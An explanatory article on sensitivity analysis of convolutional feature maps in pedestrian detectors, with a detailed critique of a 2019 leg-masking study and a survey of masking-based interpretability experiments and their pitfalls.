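# Sensitivity analysis of feature maps in convolutional networks: finding learned weaknesses, and the limits of what it shows

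## Feature maps, object detectors and two meanings of sensitivity

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a series of layers, each of which applies small grids of learned numbers to the output of the layer before it. A network used as an object detector takes a camera image and returns boxes around the cars, cyclists or pedestrians in it, each with a class and a confidence score. The layers in between produce hundreds or thousands of intermediate images, called feature maps. These result from training rather than design by hand. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numbers until its boxes agree with those that people have drawn on a large set of example images.

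Sensitivity analysis of feature maps is a group of methods for finding out what a trained detector relies on. An analyst changes the image or the feature maps and measures the effect later in the network, usually to check for safety problems. For example, a pedestrian detector can do well on a test set and still depend heavily on seeing people's legs, so a car that uses it may fail to detect someone standing behind a parked vehicle.

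### How a filter makes a feature map

A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It repeats this across the image, and the finished grid is the feature map. Because the filter has to stay inside the image, the map is a little smaller than the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter, which fits into a 3 × 3 input in four positions and so produces a 2 × 2 map. Designers often add a border of zeros around the input to prevent this shrinkage.

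Suppose the 2 × 2 filter has −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells. The sum is 2 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 over a patch of even brightness, and −2 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. High values in this map therefore mark vertical edges with dark on the left and bright on the right.

Most convolutional networks then apply rectification, which sets every negative value to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The −2 becomes 0, so a bright-to-dark edge has the same value in this map as a blank wall, and another filter has to detect it. Rectification allows a stack of layers to compute functions that a single weighted sum cannot. It also means that a small change in the image can leave a map's values at zero, which complicates the measurements discussed below.

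A layer holds many filters, each with its own numbered position, or channel, and each produces one map. From the second layer on, a filter runs across all the maps of the layer before it. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes the arithmetic: the filter has a separate grid of weights for each incoming map, and the network adds the separate results, position by position, into a single output map. With rectification and a learned constant (the bias), the whole step for channel *k* is

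new map *k* = max(0, sum over incoming maps *j* of (map *j* ∗ weights *jk*) + bias *k*),

where ∗ stands for the slide, multiply and add just described.

*SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network designed for devices with little memory. The network's input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which counts as three incoming maps (red, green and blue). The first layer moves 96 filters across the image two pixels at a time and produces 96 maps of 111 × 111. In fire6, a block near the middle of the network, the maps are only 27 × 27, but there are 384 of them, half from 1 × 1 filters and half from 3 × 3 filters. Each 3 × 3 filter spans 48 incoming maps, so it has 3 × 3 × 48 = 432 weights, plus a bias. "Channel 72" of a layer means the output of the same filter, with the same weights, for every image.

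One step across a 27 × 27 map corresponds to about eight pixels of the original image, and each value depends on a much wider patch. Maps in the middle and later layers can therefore take high values for something as large as a pair of legs, although training does not require a map to match any object or body part that has a name.

### From maps to boxes, and from boxes to misses

A detector needs one more layer to turn its last feature maps into boxes. *DenseBox* (2015) has about the simplest arrangement. Its output is a grid with a quarter of the image's height and width and with five channels. At each position, the first channel holds a score for the presence of an object and the other four hold the distances to the edges of its box, so every position gives one box. *SqueezeDet* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016), a detector for automated driving, places *K* reference boxes of preset shapes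 at every position. For each reference box, the last layer computes four numbers that shift and stretch it, one confidence score, and a probability for each of *C* classes, which makes *K* × (4 + 1 + *C*) values per position. With three classes, each reference box has eight values.

This last layer is convolutional, so the raw confidence at each position is a weighted sum of the feature map values around it. A squashing function then maps this sum into the range from 0 to 1. The function preserves order, so a threshold on the final confidence is equivalent to some threshold on the raw sum.

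A detector's raw output contains many overlapping boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards others that overlap it too much. A confidence threshold then removes boxes with low scores. Evaluators compare the remaining boxes with those that human annotators drew, usually by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual minimum for pedestrians is 0.5, which is lenient. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) justifies it on the grounds that human bodies change shape so much.

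A detector can miss a person because its box is badly placed as well as because its score is low, so the details of matching can matter when part of the person is hidden. In CityPersons, a common benchmark of street scenes, the annotated box covers the whole body, including any hidden part. Suppose this box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same width around only the visible upper half. The overlap is 2,000 pixels and the union 4,000, so the ratio is 0.5. The detector has missed this person under the rule in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), which requires a ratio above 0.5, but has found them under the rule in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), which requires 0.5 or more.

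The miss rate is the share of annotated people without a matching box. It is hard to interpret without knowing the confidence threshold. On about 195,000 annotated pedestrians, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the detector ALFNet missed 7.17% with no threshold, 34.11% at a threshold of 0.25 and 60.62% at 0.75. For another detector, Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate rose only from 1.20% to 10.80%. A lower threshold reduces misses but also produces more boxes around things that are not people.

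Benchmarks avoid relying on a single threshold by averaging over several. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, which the evaluator picks so that the detector makes between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image. Feifel and colleagues list published CityPersons results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. On the "reasonable" subset, where at least 65% of the person is visible, the log-average miss rates range from 8.7% to 11.0%. On the heavily occluded subset, where less than 65% is visible, they range from 32.6% to 53.3%. Detectors of that generation had trouble with partly hidden people, but we can't tell from these rates which internal features failed.

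### Response and influence

This is where sensitivity analysis comes in, and where its name causes confusion, because people use the word "sensitivity" for two different quantities.

One meaning of sensitivity is the response of a feature map, or how much the map changes when the image changes. To measure it, an analyst runs the network on an image, covers part of the image, runs the network again and subtracts one activation from the other. The measurement doesn't use the detector's output. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) reports a sensitivity analysis of a pedestrian detector that measures this response.

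The other meaning is the influence of a feature map, which is how much the output changes when the map changes and the image stays the same. An analyst can measure this influence by switching the map off and running the remaining layers, or by computing a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the map's activation.

What anyone concerned with safety wants to know is how the output changes when the image changes, and for that both quantities are necessary. For small changes they combine in a simple way:

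change in score ≈ sum over maps of (influence per unit of activation × response).

The sum runs over all the maps of one layer. Adding maps from several layers would count the same effect more than once, since changes in a later layer result from changes in an earlier one. Strictly, the sum also runs over every position within each map, but one number per map is enough to see how the relation works.

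Take a detector whose score depends on just two maps, one with high activation for legs and one for torsos. On the original image the leg map stands at 5 and the torso map at 4. Covering the legs cuts the leg map to 0.5 and leaves the torso map at 4. The detector reports a person if the raw score is at least 3. Now let there be two versions of the final layer:

| | Score = 0.1 × legs + 1.0 × torso | Score = 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × torso |
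|---|---|---|
| Response of the leg map | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Influence of the leg map, per unit | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score, legs visible | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Score, legs covered | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Outcome, legs covered | person detected | person missed |

Everything an analyst could measure inside the network up to the last layer is identical in the two columns. The leg map loses nine tenths of its activation in both, but the score falls by 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 in one and by 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 in the other. The drop in activation alone therefore can't distinguish a detector that hardly uses legs from one that can't do without them. Knowing only the influences isn't enough either, because a weight of 0.9 on the leg map does no harm in a setting where nothing makes that map's activation fall.

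In this example the relation is exact, since the score is a plain weighted sum. In a real network it is an approximation, and the literature on pruning (removing parts of a network to make it cheaper to run) gives the clearest account of what it leaves out. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to know which feature maps they could delete with the least damage. The direct way is to delete each map in turn and run the data through the network every time, and VGG-16, a network that they tested, has 4,224 convolutional maps. They therefore estimated the effect from the gradient. If *h* is the activation of a map and *C* the cost (the error that training tries to minimise), then

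*C*(map deleted) = *C*(map present) − gradient × *h* + remainder.

This is the relation above, with the cost replacing the detection score and the response fixed at −*h*, the drop from the current activation to zero. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies the same step to a single activation. The remainder equals *h*²/2 times the second derivative of the cost at some point between 0 and *h*. Molchanov and colleagues dropped it, mainly because it requires a lot of computation and partly because they expected rectification to keep it small.

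The first problem is that the error grows with the square of the change where the second derivative stays roughly constant, so a change ten times as large brings an error about a hundred times as large. Covering half of a person is a large change. In networks made of weighted sums and rectification, the raw score follows a straight line exactly until a later unit switches between zero and a positive value, which changes the slope. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, legs − 3). When the leg map is at 5, the unit outputs 2 and its gradient is 1. If the leg map falls to 0.5, the gradient predicts a drop of 4.5, but the output drops by only 2, to 0.

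The relation also fails when one map can substitute for another. Suppose the leg map is still at 5 and the torso map at 4, and the score is the larger of the two, which a network can compute with rectification as torso + max(0, legs − torso). At this starting point the leg map has an influence of 1 per unit and the torso map has none. The relation therefore predicts that covering the legs will lower the score to 0.5 and cause a miss. In fact the score falls only to 4, because the torso map determines it once the leg map drops below 4, and the detector still reports the person thanks to a map that had no influence at the starting point.

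Molchanov and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities they treat as independent are not. One remedy is to include the second-order term of the expansion, as some pruning methods described in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) do. This term uses the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of quantities. With one number per map, VGG-16 has about 8.9 million such pairs. The second-order term would still not help in the legs-or-torso case, because all the second derivatives are zero at the starting point and the switch happens only once the leg map has dropped below 4. The only reliable way to check the effect of a large change is to make the change and look at the output.

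### When a reliance counts as a weakness

A detector's strong reliance on legs becomes a learned weakness when it makes the detector miss people under conditions it will meet in use. The reliance is harmless where legs are always in view, but a car in a city will encounter people whose legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues start from a requirement to detect people who are partly behind street furniture or baby strollers, and they identify undue focus on the lower body as a fault that ordinary test sets may not reveal.

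Khoshkdahan and colleagues give the most direct figures on how much this matters. They compared miss rates for pedestrians with a given joint hidden and with the same joint visible, across eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for an arm or shoulder joint, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, an ear or the nose. They write that the typical case is a person behind a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle. Because they compared people in existing photographs, and someone whose ankles are hidden often has hidden knees and hips as well, the 21.1-point difference is not the effect of hiding one joint.

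Not all of that loss is a defect, since a half-hidden person gives any detector less information. But the gap varies widely between detectors. For a hidden ankle, it is about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN and about 33 for the general-purpose versions of YOLOv12. Some of this difference may reflect how each detector scales its confidence scores, because a fixed threshold of 0.25 is stricter for some than for others. Still, the missing pixels alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, because both detectors received the same images.

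## The 2019 pedestrian study: a case report

Burton and colleagues, of the car-parts supplier Bosch and the University of York, published their pedestrian experiment in September 2019 in a paper for a workshop on AI safety engineering. The paper is mainly about how to judge evidence in safety arguments, and the experiment takes up about two of its thirteen pages. They used it to check how well a test set that includes partly hidden people exposes the faults that make a detector miss such people. They found feature maps that were active over people's lower bodies in more than 80% of cases, but in 25% or fewer once a mask covered that area.

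That is a large effect, but it is a change inside the network, and the paper has no figures on how the detections changed.

### The procedure

The authors trained SqueezeNet on the CityPersons street scenes. SqueezeNet by itself only assigns a class to a whole image, so they must have added a layer that outputs boxes. *Hardwareunterstütztes Machine Learning für hochautomatisiertes Fahren* (Schorn, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2020), the final report of a Bosch project, describes a pedestrian detector that combines SqueezeNet with a box-proposing layer, as SqueezeDet does. The report lists the 2019 paper among the project's publications. The detector is probably the same network, though Schorn and colleagues don't confirm it.

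The authors first displayed feature maps as pictures, a method they took from François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, and looked for maps with high values over the lower part of people's bodies. They then covered the lower 50% of every pedestrian the detector had found, ran the network on the masked images and compared the activations with those from the original images. This comparison used 383 images from Munich.

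The masks were applied to the detector's own boxes, so the sample includes some objects that the detector mistook for people, such as a road sign in one of the example images. It also leaves out everyone the detector missed in the original images, and those are the people who matter most for safety.

### When a map counts as active

For each box, the authors compared two averages from the same feature map. The map counts as active if

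mean activation in the lower half of the box > mean activation over the whole map.

Take a map of 4 × 4 values in which one person's box covers the two middle columns from top to bottom. The lower half of the box is the block of four values at the bottom centre:

```
0  0  0  0
0  1  1  0
1  6  5  0
0  5  4  1
```

These four values average (6 + 5 + 5 + 4)/4 = 5. The whole map averages 24/16 = 1.5, so it is active. Suppose a mask over the person's legs reduces the four values to 0, 1, 0 and 0 and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. The four values in the lower half then average 0.25, and the whole map averages 5/16, or about 0.31, so it is inactive.

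The yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the activation changed. If the mask had reduced the four values to 1 each, the lower half would have lost 80% of its activation, but the map would still count as active because 1 exceeds the new whole-map average of 0.5.

A bigger problem is that the criterion ignores the upper body. Suppose a map has the value 5 at all eight positions inside the box and 0 everywhere else. It responds to whole people, but it meets the criterion because its lower four values exceed the whole-map average of 2.5. If a mask then reduces those four values to 0, the map fails because they are below the new average of 1.25. A map for whole people and a map for legs can therefore produce the same two results. The authors may have excluded whole-body maps when they looked at the pictures, but the statistics don't show whether they did.

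### The results and the authors' conclusions

The paper's table has ten rows. SqueezeNet consists mostly of blocks named fire2 to fire9. Each block first condenses its input into a few maps ("squeeze"), then computes a larger number of new maps with 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters ("expand") and joins these into one stack ("concat"). The "maxpool" step between blocks shrinks every map by keeping only the highest value in each small window.

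| Layer | Channel | Active, image unmasked | Active, lower half masked | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire5/expand3x3 | 108 | 80.68% | 25.0% | 56 |
| maxpool5 | 236 | 84.81% | 25.0% | 60 |
| fire6/squeeze1x1 | 5 | 81.62% | 14.67% | 67 |
| fire6/expand3x3 | 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% | 80 |
| fire6/concat | 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% | 60 |
| fire7/expand3x3 | 74 | 80.29% | 19.67% | 61 |
| fire7/concat | 266 | 80.29% | 17.67% | 63 |
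| fire8/concat | 20 | 85.3% | 18.33% | 67 |
| fire8/concat | 165 | 80.52% | 21.67% | 59 |
| fire9/squeeze1x1 | 49 | 80.95% | 20.5% | 60 |

The unmasked values range from 80.29% to 85.3%, and the masked values from 5.0% to 25.0%. The drops range from about 56 percentage points to about 80 for channel 72 of fire6.

Burton and colleagues concluded that these maps are particularly sensitive to the visibility of the lower body. They argued that evaluating the detector's predictions alone would not have revealed what caused each prediction, and that this is a reason to reconsider how well test sets can find faults related to hidden body parts. They also proposed extending the analysis to other maps to find further weaknesses, which engineers could then address by retraining some layers or the whole network. In their summary, they go further and write that the analysis highlighted weaknesses in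 the trained function.

In the version they submitted to the workshop, Burton and colleagues also concluded that the network "has learned features and is sensitive to particular body parts". The accepted version omits this sentence. They don't explain the deletion, but it makes the paper more accurate, because the table describes ten selected entries and the sentence described the whole network.

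### From active maps to a weak detector

The experiment measured response and not influence, so it can't establish the claim about weaknesses in the trained function.

The miss rate on the masked images would have been the most direct evidence, and the authors could have measured it with little extra computation. To record the activations of Fire9, the last block before the output, they had already run almost the entire network on every masked image. Running the few remaining layers would have given them the predicted boxes, but they don't report how many of the masked people the detector still found.

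Even with that number, they would have needed a standard to compare it with. The requirement they set out to examine is that the detector should find pedestrians when "C%" of the person is hidden, but the paper never gives a value for C. Some loss from hiding the legs would be normal. To be a sign of undue reliance on legs, it would have to be clearly larger than the loss from hiding an equal area of the upper body. The paper reports neither that comparison nor one with a mask of the same size over the background.

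The missing masks matter for the maps as well as the boxes. A map that responds to clothing texture, or to the outline of any upright object, would also become less active over the lower half of a box when a mask removes that feature. So would the whole-body map in the example above. Covering the upper half would separate these cases. A leg map should stay active over the legs, while a whole-body map should become less active over the head and torso.

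A value of 25% is also hard to interpret without a figure for ordinary background. If a few positions in a map hold high values and the rest are close to zero, the average lies above most of the values, and a random patch of road would pass the criterion in far fewer than half of all cases. A masked value of 25% could then mean that the network responds to the covered legs no more than to background, or that it still responds somewhat to the person. Running the same test on random patches of the same size would distinguish these two explanations.

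### How the maps and the cases were chosen

The authors picked these maps because they were active over lower bodies, so the unmasked column only confirms, by counting, what they had already seen by eye. The new information is in the masked column. All ten unmasked values lie just above 80%, as they would if the authors had kept only maps above an 80% cut-off, although they mention none.

The selection also limits what we can learn from the table about the rest of the network. Blocks fire5 to fire9 contain 2,304 maps (256 from squeeze filters and 2,048 from expand filters), going by the layer sizes Iandola and colleagues give for SqueezeNet. Burton and colleagues don't say how many they inspected or how the others behaved. Just as many maps could respond to heads and shoulders, and a detector with both kinds might work well when legs are hidden.

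The percentages seem to be the share of cases in which the criterion held, but the authors don't define a case. A case is unlikely to be an image, because only two of the twenty values (80.68% and 21.67%) correspond to a whole number out of 383. All ten masked values, however, correspond to whole numbers out of 600 (14.67% is 88 and 20.5% is 123), and no smaller total fits all ten. None of the unmasked values fits 600.

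The masked column therefore probably uses 600 boxes, or a multiple of that, and the unmasked column some other number. If so, the two columns don't cover exactly the same people. This mismatch probably doesn't explain drops of 56 points or more, and neither does chance, because with 600 independent boxes the sampling error on a value of 25% is about 3.5 points either way. But comparing each box before and after masking would have avoided the mismatch and shown how many maps switched off for each person.

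### Ten rows, but probably seven maps

The channel numbers point to a further problem, which the authors don't discuss. Some rows appear to describe the same map twice.

In Iandola and colleagues' design, fire6 has 384 maps, 192 of them from 1 × 1 filters. If these come first in the joined stack, the channel number of every 3 × 3 map rises by 192. Channel 72 of the 3 × 3 maps then becomes channel 72 + 192 = 264, which is the channel in the next row of the table. Fire7 has the same sizes, so its channel 74 becomes 74 + 192 = 266, again the channel in the next row. Fire5 has 128 maps of each kind, so its channel 108 becomes 108 + 128 = 236. Pooling keeps the numbering, so this should be the same map as channel 236 of maxpool5.

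| Earlier entry | Later entry | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire5/expand3x3, 108 | maxpool5, 236 | 80.68% and 84.81% | 25.0% and 25.0% |
| fire6/expand3x3, 72 | fire6/concat, 264 | 84.63% and 84.63% | 5.0% and 25.0% |
| fire7/expand3x3, 74 | fire7/concat, 266 | 80.29% and 80.29% | 19.67% and 17.67% |

Three exact matches among hundreds of channels are unlikely to be a coincidence, and in two of the pairs the unmasked values agree to the second decimal. Public code supports the assumed order. Both notebook.community's *SqueezeNet v1.1*, written for the Keras library, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.squeezenet* put the 1 × 1 maps first. SqueezeNet 1.1 has a pooling step after fire5, which fits the row "maxpool5", whereas the original paper's version pools after fire4 and fire8.

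A little evidence also suggests that the Bosch detector kept the standard layer sizes. Schorn and colleagues report that it has about 750,000 parameters. Without its final classification layer, SqueezeNet has about 735,000 in the original version and 722,000 in version 1.1, which leaves a plausible number of parameters for the layer that outputs boxes.

On this reading, the table covers seven maps. They are not independent, because the network computes each later layer from earlier ones, so a change in fire5 can carry through to fire9.

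If channel 72 and channel 264 of fire6 are the same map, they should have the same masked value, but the table gives 5.0% for one and 25.0% for the other. Rectification could explain a difference. In the Keras code of notebook.community, the layer named "expand3x3" outputs the raw sums, a separate layer then sets the negative ones to zero, and "concat" joins the results. Schorn and colleagues' project used Keras, and the table's layer names nearly match those in this code, so the authors may have read one row of each pair before rectification and the other after.

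Rectification can change whether a map counts as active. Suppose the four values in the lower half of a box are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the twelve other values in the map are 0.5 each. Before rectification, the lower half averages 0 and the whole map averages 0.375, so the map is inactive. After rectification, the averages are 0.75 and about 0.56, so the map is active.

This explanation only partly fits. Rectification would have to raise the masked value in fire6 by 20 percentage points and lower the one in fire7 by 2, yet leave the unmasked values in both blocks unchanged to two decimals. A copying error or a separate run for some rows could also explain the discrepancy.

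If the rectification account is right, the table's most impressive figure, the 5.0% for channel 72, would describe values that the rest of the network does not receive. Later layers receive only the rectified values, so the relevant figure for the detector's output would be the 25.0% in the "concat" row. That would still be a drop of about 60 points, in line with the other maps.

### What the experiment supports and what would complete it

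The experiment supports the modest claim that, in one trained network and on images from one city, several maps' activation over the lower half of a detected person depends on the pixels there. Each value in a middle layer depends on a wide patch of the image, so these maps could have stayed active below a visible torso even when the legs were hidden, but they mostly did not. They would probably contribute little to detecting someone standing behind a parked car.

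Whether the car then fails to detect that person depends on the rest of the network. The easiest way to find out is to reuse the masked images and record the detector's boxes and confidence scores, then do the same with masks of equal size over the upper half of the body and over the background. If covering the legs causes many more misses than covering the head and torso, the detector depends heavily on legs, whichever maps are responsible.

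To show that these particular maps are responsible, the study could switch off all seven while leaving the image intact, and compare the damage with that from switching off seven other maps in the same layers. A more demanding test would mask the legs but restore the seven maps to their values on the original image. If the lost detections return, masking the legs caused the loss by changing those maps. It would also help to select the maps on images from one city, test them on images from another, and publish the results for all 2,304 maps, so that readers could see how unusual the leg maps are.

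Most of the tools for this existed in the Bosch project. Schorn and colleagues describe the log-average miss rate as an evaluation measure, and they measured a 10% loss in it after removing 16% of the filters from another pedestrian detector, based on the VGG network. They also built a Keras program that simulates hardware faults by flipping single bits in a network's activations, and they note that the features within one layer differ in how well they tolerate such errors. This is a way of measuring the features' influence, although they used it for a different purpose. They don't report applying any of these tools to the leg maps.

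Burton and colleagues said they would extend the sensitivity analysis to a wider range of features. Schorn and colleagues gave no such results in their October 2020 report, but they recommended that engineers check what a network has learned and look for systematic errors in separate parts of the input space, because test-set statistics are not enough. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd later took up the more general question of how uncertainty affects the confidence a safety argument deserves.

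## Experiments that cover part of the image

Masking experiments are several years older than the 2019 pedestrian study. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognises an object itself or only its surroundings. They had trained their network on about 1.3 million ImageNet images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They plotted both numbers against the position of the square.

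The probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the object, so the network depended on the object and not just its background. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the map's activation and the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

In their other two examples, the two plots differ. The strongest map for a picture of a car responded to the lettering on the car's side, but the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. The map with the strongest response in its layer can therefore be a poor indicator of what the output depends on. The 2019 pedestrian study recorded activations without scores, so it could not have revealed a case like the car.

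### Does the same part change the same features?

Zeiler and Fergus also asked whether covering the same part of the face has the same effect on the network in different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the left eye in all of them, and compared the changes across a whole layer. For image *i*, let *x*(*i*) be the list of all activations in the layer and *x′*(*i*) the same list after masking. Then

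ε(*i*) = *x*(*i*) − *x′*(*i*)

Δ = sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of *H*(sign ε(*i*), sign ε(*j*)).

The sign of each change is +, − or 0, and *H* is the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists differ. A low Δ means the mask changed the same activations in the same direction for every dog.

Suppose a layer has four activations, and masking the left eye gives differences of 3, 0, −1 and 0.2 in one dog and 0.5, 0, −2 and −0.1 in another. The signs are +, 0, −, + and +, 0, −, −, so they differ in one of four places. The sizes are ignored, so a difference of 3 counts as a match for one of 0.5.

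The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are probably averages and not the raw sum:

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a more consistent effect than masking a random part. The result for the nose is weaker because its range overlaps with that for random parts. In layer 7 the difference almost disappears. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers have to distinguish between breeds.

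They took the layer 5 result as a sign that the network matches the same part across images to some degree, but position could explain some of the result. The output of layer 5 keeps a 6 × 6 grid of positions for each of its 256 maps, and a mask mostly changes the activations near it. The left eyes of dogs that face the camera are probably in similar places, while the random masks were in different ones. Averaging each map over its grid before the comparison would have removed most of the effect of position.

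With that correction, the test would suit pedestrians well. It would show whether covering people's legs changes the same maps from one person to the next, using the whole layer instead of a few maps chosen in advance.

### Predicting the effect by eye

Burton and colleagues found their leg maps by looking at pictures. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can use pictures to predict a mask's effect on a channel. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels filled with the average colour of the area it covered. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the channel's average activation the most, and in the other where it lowered it the least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

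Four groups of 50 people also saw nine reference images for the channel. Depending on the group, these were photographs that activate it strongly, synthetic images optimised to activate it, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for one important patch. A fifth group saw no references.

Guessing would give 50% correct answers. The group without references reached 60%, and the other groups reached 66% to 67%, whichever kind of image they saw. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Two simple rules came close to these results, with 63% each. One was to always choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the other was to always choose the copy in which the square hid the area with less contrast.

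This doesn't discredit the choice of maps in the 2019 study, because Burton and colleagues looked at the activations laid out over the image, which are more direct evidence than examples from other photographs. But it is a good reason not to infer what a map depends on from a gallery of images that activate it. Measuring the effect of a mask takes one extra run of the network and is far more reliable.

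### When the mask causes the effect

A mask removes part of an image and puts something in its place, usually a uniform patch with straight edges. Convolutional filters respond to edges, and the training images contain few patches of this kind. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing content or the patch itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how large the second effect can be. They compared ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them as a set. They could leave patches out of the transformer's input, but had to paint them black for ResNet-50 because a convolutional network needs a complete image.

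Researchers removed more and more patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. A transformer tended to keep its original prediction or move to a related class. It also did much better than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out its patches instead of leaving them out of the input, so some of its advantage comes from the architecture.

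This bias can make explanations built from masks unreliable. LIME, a popular method, covers many random combinations of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the answer. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and found that the resulting lists of important regions agreed with each other barely more than random lists would. Covering the regions LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than covering random ones.

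When the researchers removed half of the patches at random during training, ResNet-50 became much less sensitive to black patches, and LIME's rankings began to beat random ones. But retraining produces a different network, so an engineer who needs evidence about the detector in a particular car can't assume that the retrained copy has the same weaknesses.

The bias is probably smaller for a mask over a pair of legs than for dozens of scattered black squares. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. However, they also covered the people in 21,634 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and checked which other objects the networks identified. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the transformer's, so a mask over one person may also disturb a convolutional network's predictions about the rest of the scene.

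### Grey, blurred, noisy and in-painted masks

The choice of filling strongly affects how much of an object remains recognisable. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, filled in the exact outline of each bird in four ways, and counted how often a classifier still gave the right answer. One way was in-painting, in which a generative network invents content to match the surroundings.

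| Filling | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| In-painted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring leaves the most information in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each image in a separate set of 2,000, the correct class still had an average probability of about 0.32. A grey filling hides the bird's feathers but leaves its silhouette. Noise also leaves the silhouette but has the lowest score in the table, which suggests that it misleads the classifier as well as hiding the bird. A large drop in the score therefore doesn't prove that a mask has removed the object cleanly.

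Jain and colleagues found much the same bias whether they covered parts of the image with black, the average colour of the data set or random colours. Blurring those parts instead reduced the bias, but the model could still get information from the blurred areas.

One of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples shows that a grey mask can mislead. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered the background and left the car visible. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the car matters less to the classifier than its surroundings.

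In-painting the covered area avoids the unnatural patch. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compares blurring with several ways of computing the missing pixels from the surrounding ones, ranging from a local average to a generative network. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) also argues against ordinary masks, because they produce images unlike any in the data set.

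In-painting can put back what the analyst wanted to remove. When the square covered only part of the freight car, Agarwal and Nguyen's in-painting network completed the car. When they used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. Given a torso with the legs missing, it might well draw new legs, and the test would then show no reliance on legs. If it drew pavement instead, the image would show a floating torso.

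A car's camera is more likely to capture a torso above a parked vehicle or a wall, so for a safety test, a realistic picture of an obstacle is probably the best way to fill the covered area, although the network will also respond to the obstacle.

### Removing texture, shape or colour

A mask removes everything in one place, but an experiment can also weaken one kind of information across the whole image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to re-examine a well-known claim that convolutional networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The claim came from experiments with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images also filled the background, which gave it an advantage,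 and that a forced choice between two cues doesn't measure how much a network needs either of them.

They altered 800 photographs from 16 categories instead. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, weakened texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. They then divided accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals. Twenty people took the same test and saw each image for a fifth of a second.

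| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

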